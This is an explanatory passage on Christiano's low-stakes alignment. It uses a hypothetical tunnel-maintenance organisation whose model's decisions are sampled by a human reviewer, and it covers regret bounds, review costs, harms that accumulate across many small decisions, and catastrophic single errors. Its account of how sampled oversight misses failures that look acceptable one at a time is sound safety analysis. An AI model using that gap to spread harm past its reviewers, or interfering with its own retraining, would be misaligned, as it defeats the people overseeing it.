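Christiano argues in *low stakes alignment* that developers do not always need to rule out failures in advance. He calls a situation low-stakes if the effect of any small number of decisions is small. Developers can then train the model on the decisions it faces. When new kinds of questions arrive, the model may do badly for a while, but it improves as they keep retraining it, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

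If H reviews a random 1 in 200 decisions, each failure has a 1 in 200 chance of being reviewed. On average, the model will therefore have failed 200 times by the time H first sees a failure, however rare failures are. If each failure does $20 of damage, the total is $4,000, the price of ten verdicts. At $1,000 each, it is $200,000, as much as the whole label budget.

Christiano also states the goal formally. Compared with a model that always acted in people's interests, the total loss should grow no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, T is the number of decisions, and k is the number of decisions the model makes before it can learn from an earlier one. The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows.

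That would not help the organisation much, because it retrains so rarely. The total loss can never exceed ρT, so with a constant of 1, the bound is informative only if k is smaller than √T, which is about 316 for 100,000 questions. If the organisation retrained six times while working through the pool, k would be about 17,000. With k that large, it would need about 280 million questions before the bound became informative.

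Mathematicians have proved such bounds only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network. Christiano expects networks to behave similarly and knows of no experiments that clearly contradict this. He also assumes that the model cannot interfere with its own retraining.

Small mistakes can add up to a large harm. Suppose each of 10,000 decisions moves a little maintenance money away from the same district. H could review 50 of them and find each one acceptable, because the harm is visible only in the total. Christiano acknowledges that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. To detect this kind of harm, H would need to review groups of decisions as well as single ones.

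### When one mistake is ruinous

Now suppose a single wrong answer could lead to a tunnel collapse. If H reviews one decision in 200, the first such answer has a 99.5% chance of going unreviewed, and retraining the model afterwards would not undo the damage.

Random tests cannot provide enough assurance in advance either. For a 99% chance of no disaster in 100,000 questions, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 10 million. Supporting that claim would take 30 million random tests with no failures, which would cost $12 billion. Adversarial search might find some of the dangerous cases for much less, but it could not show that none were left.

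Ziegler and colleagues relied partly on a strict threshold, rejecting any passage that their classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This also rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless passages, but it hardly affected the quality of the stories because the system could write another continuation. The organisation can't discard questions in this way because it has to answer every one in its pool. Sending a quarter of them to H instead would cost $10 million.

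It would be cheaper to choose questions for H by how much damage a wrong answer could do. If only 300 questions concerned work that could endanger lives, H could judge all of them for $120,000, leaving $80,000 for training and testing the model on the rest. This would work only if someone could identify the dangerous questions before seeing the answers. A question about saving money on maintenance might look routine, even if the model's answer was to stop inspecting the tunnel.
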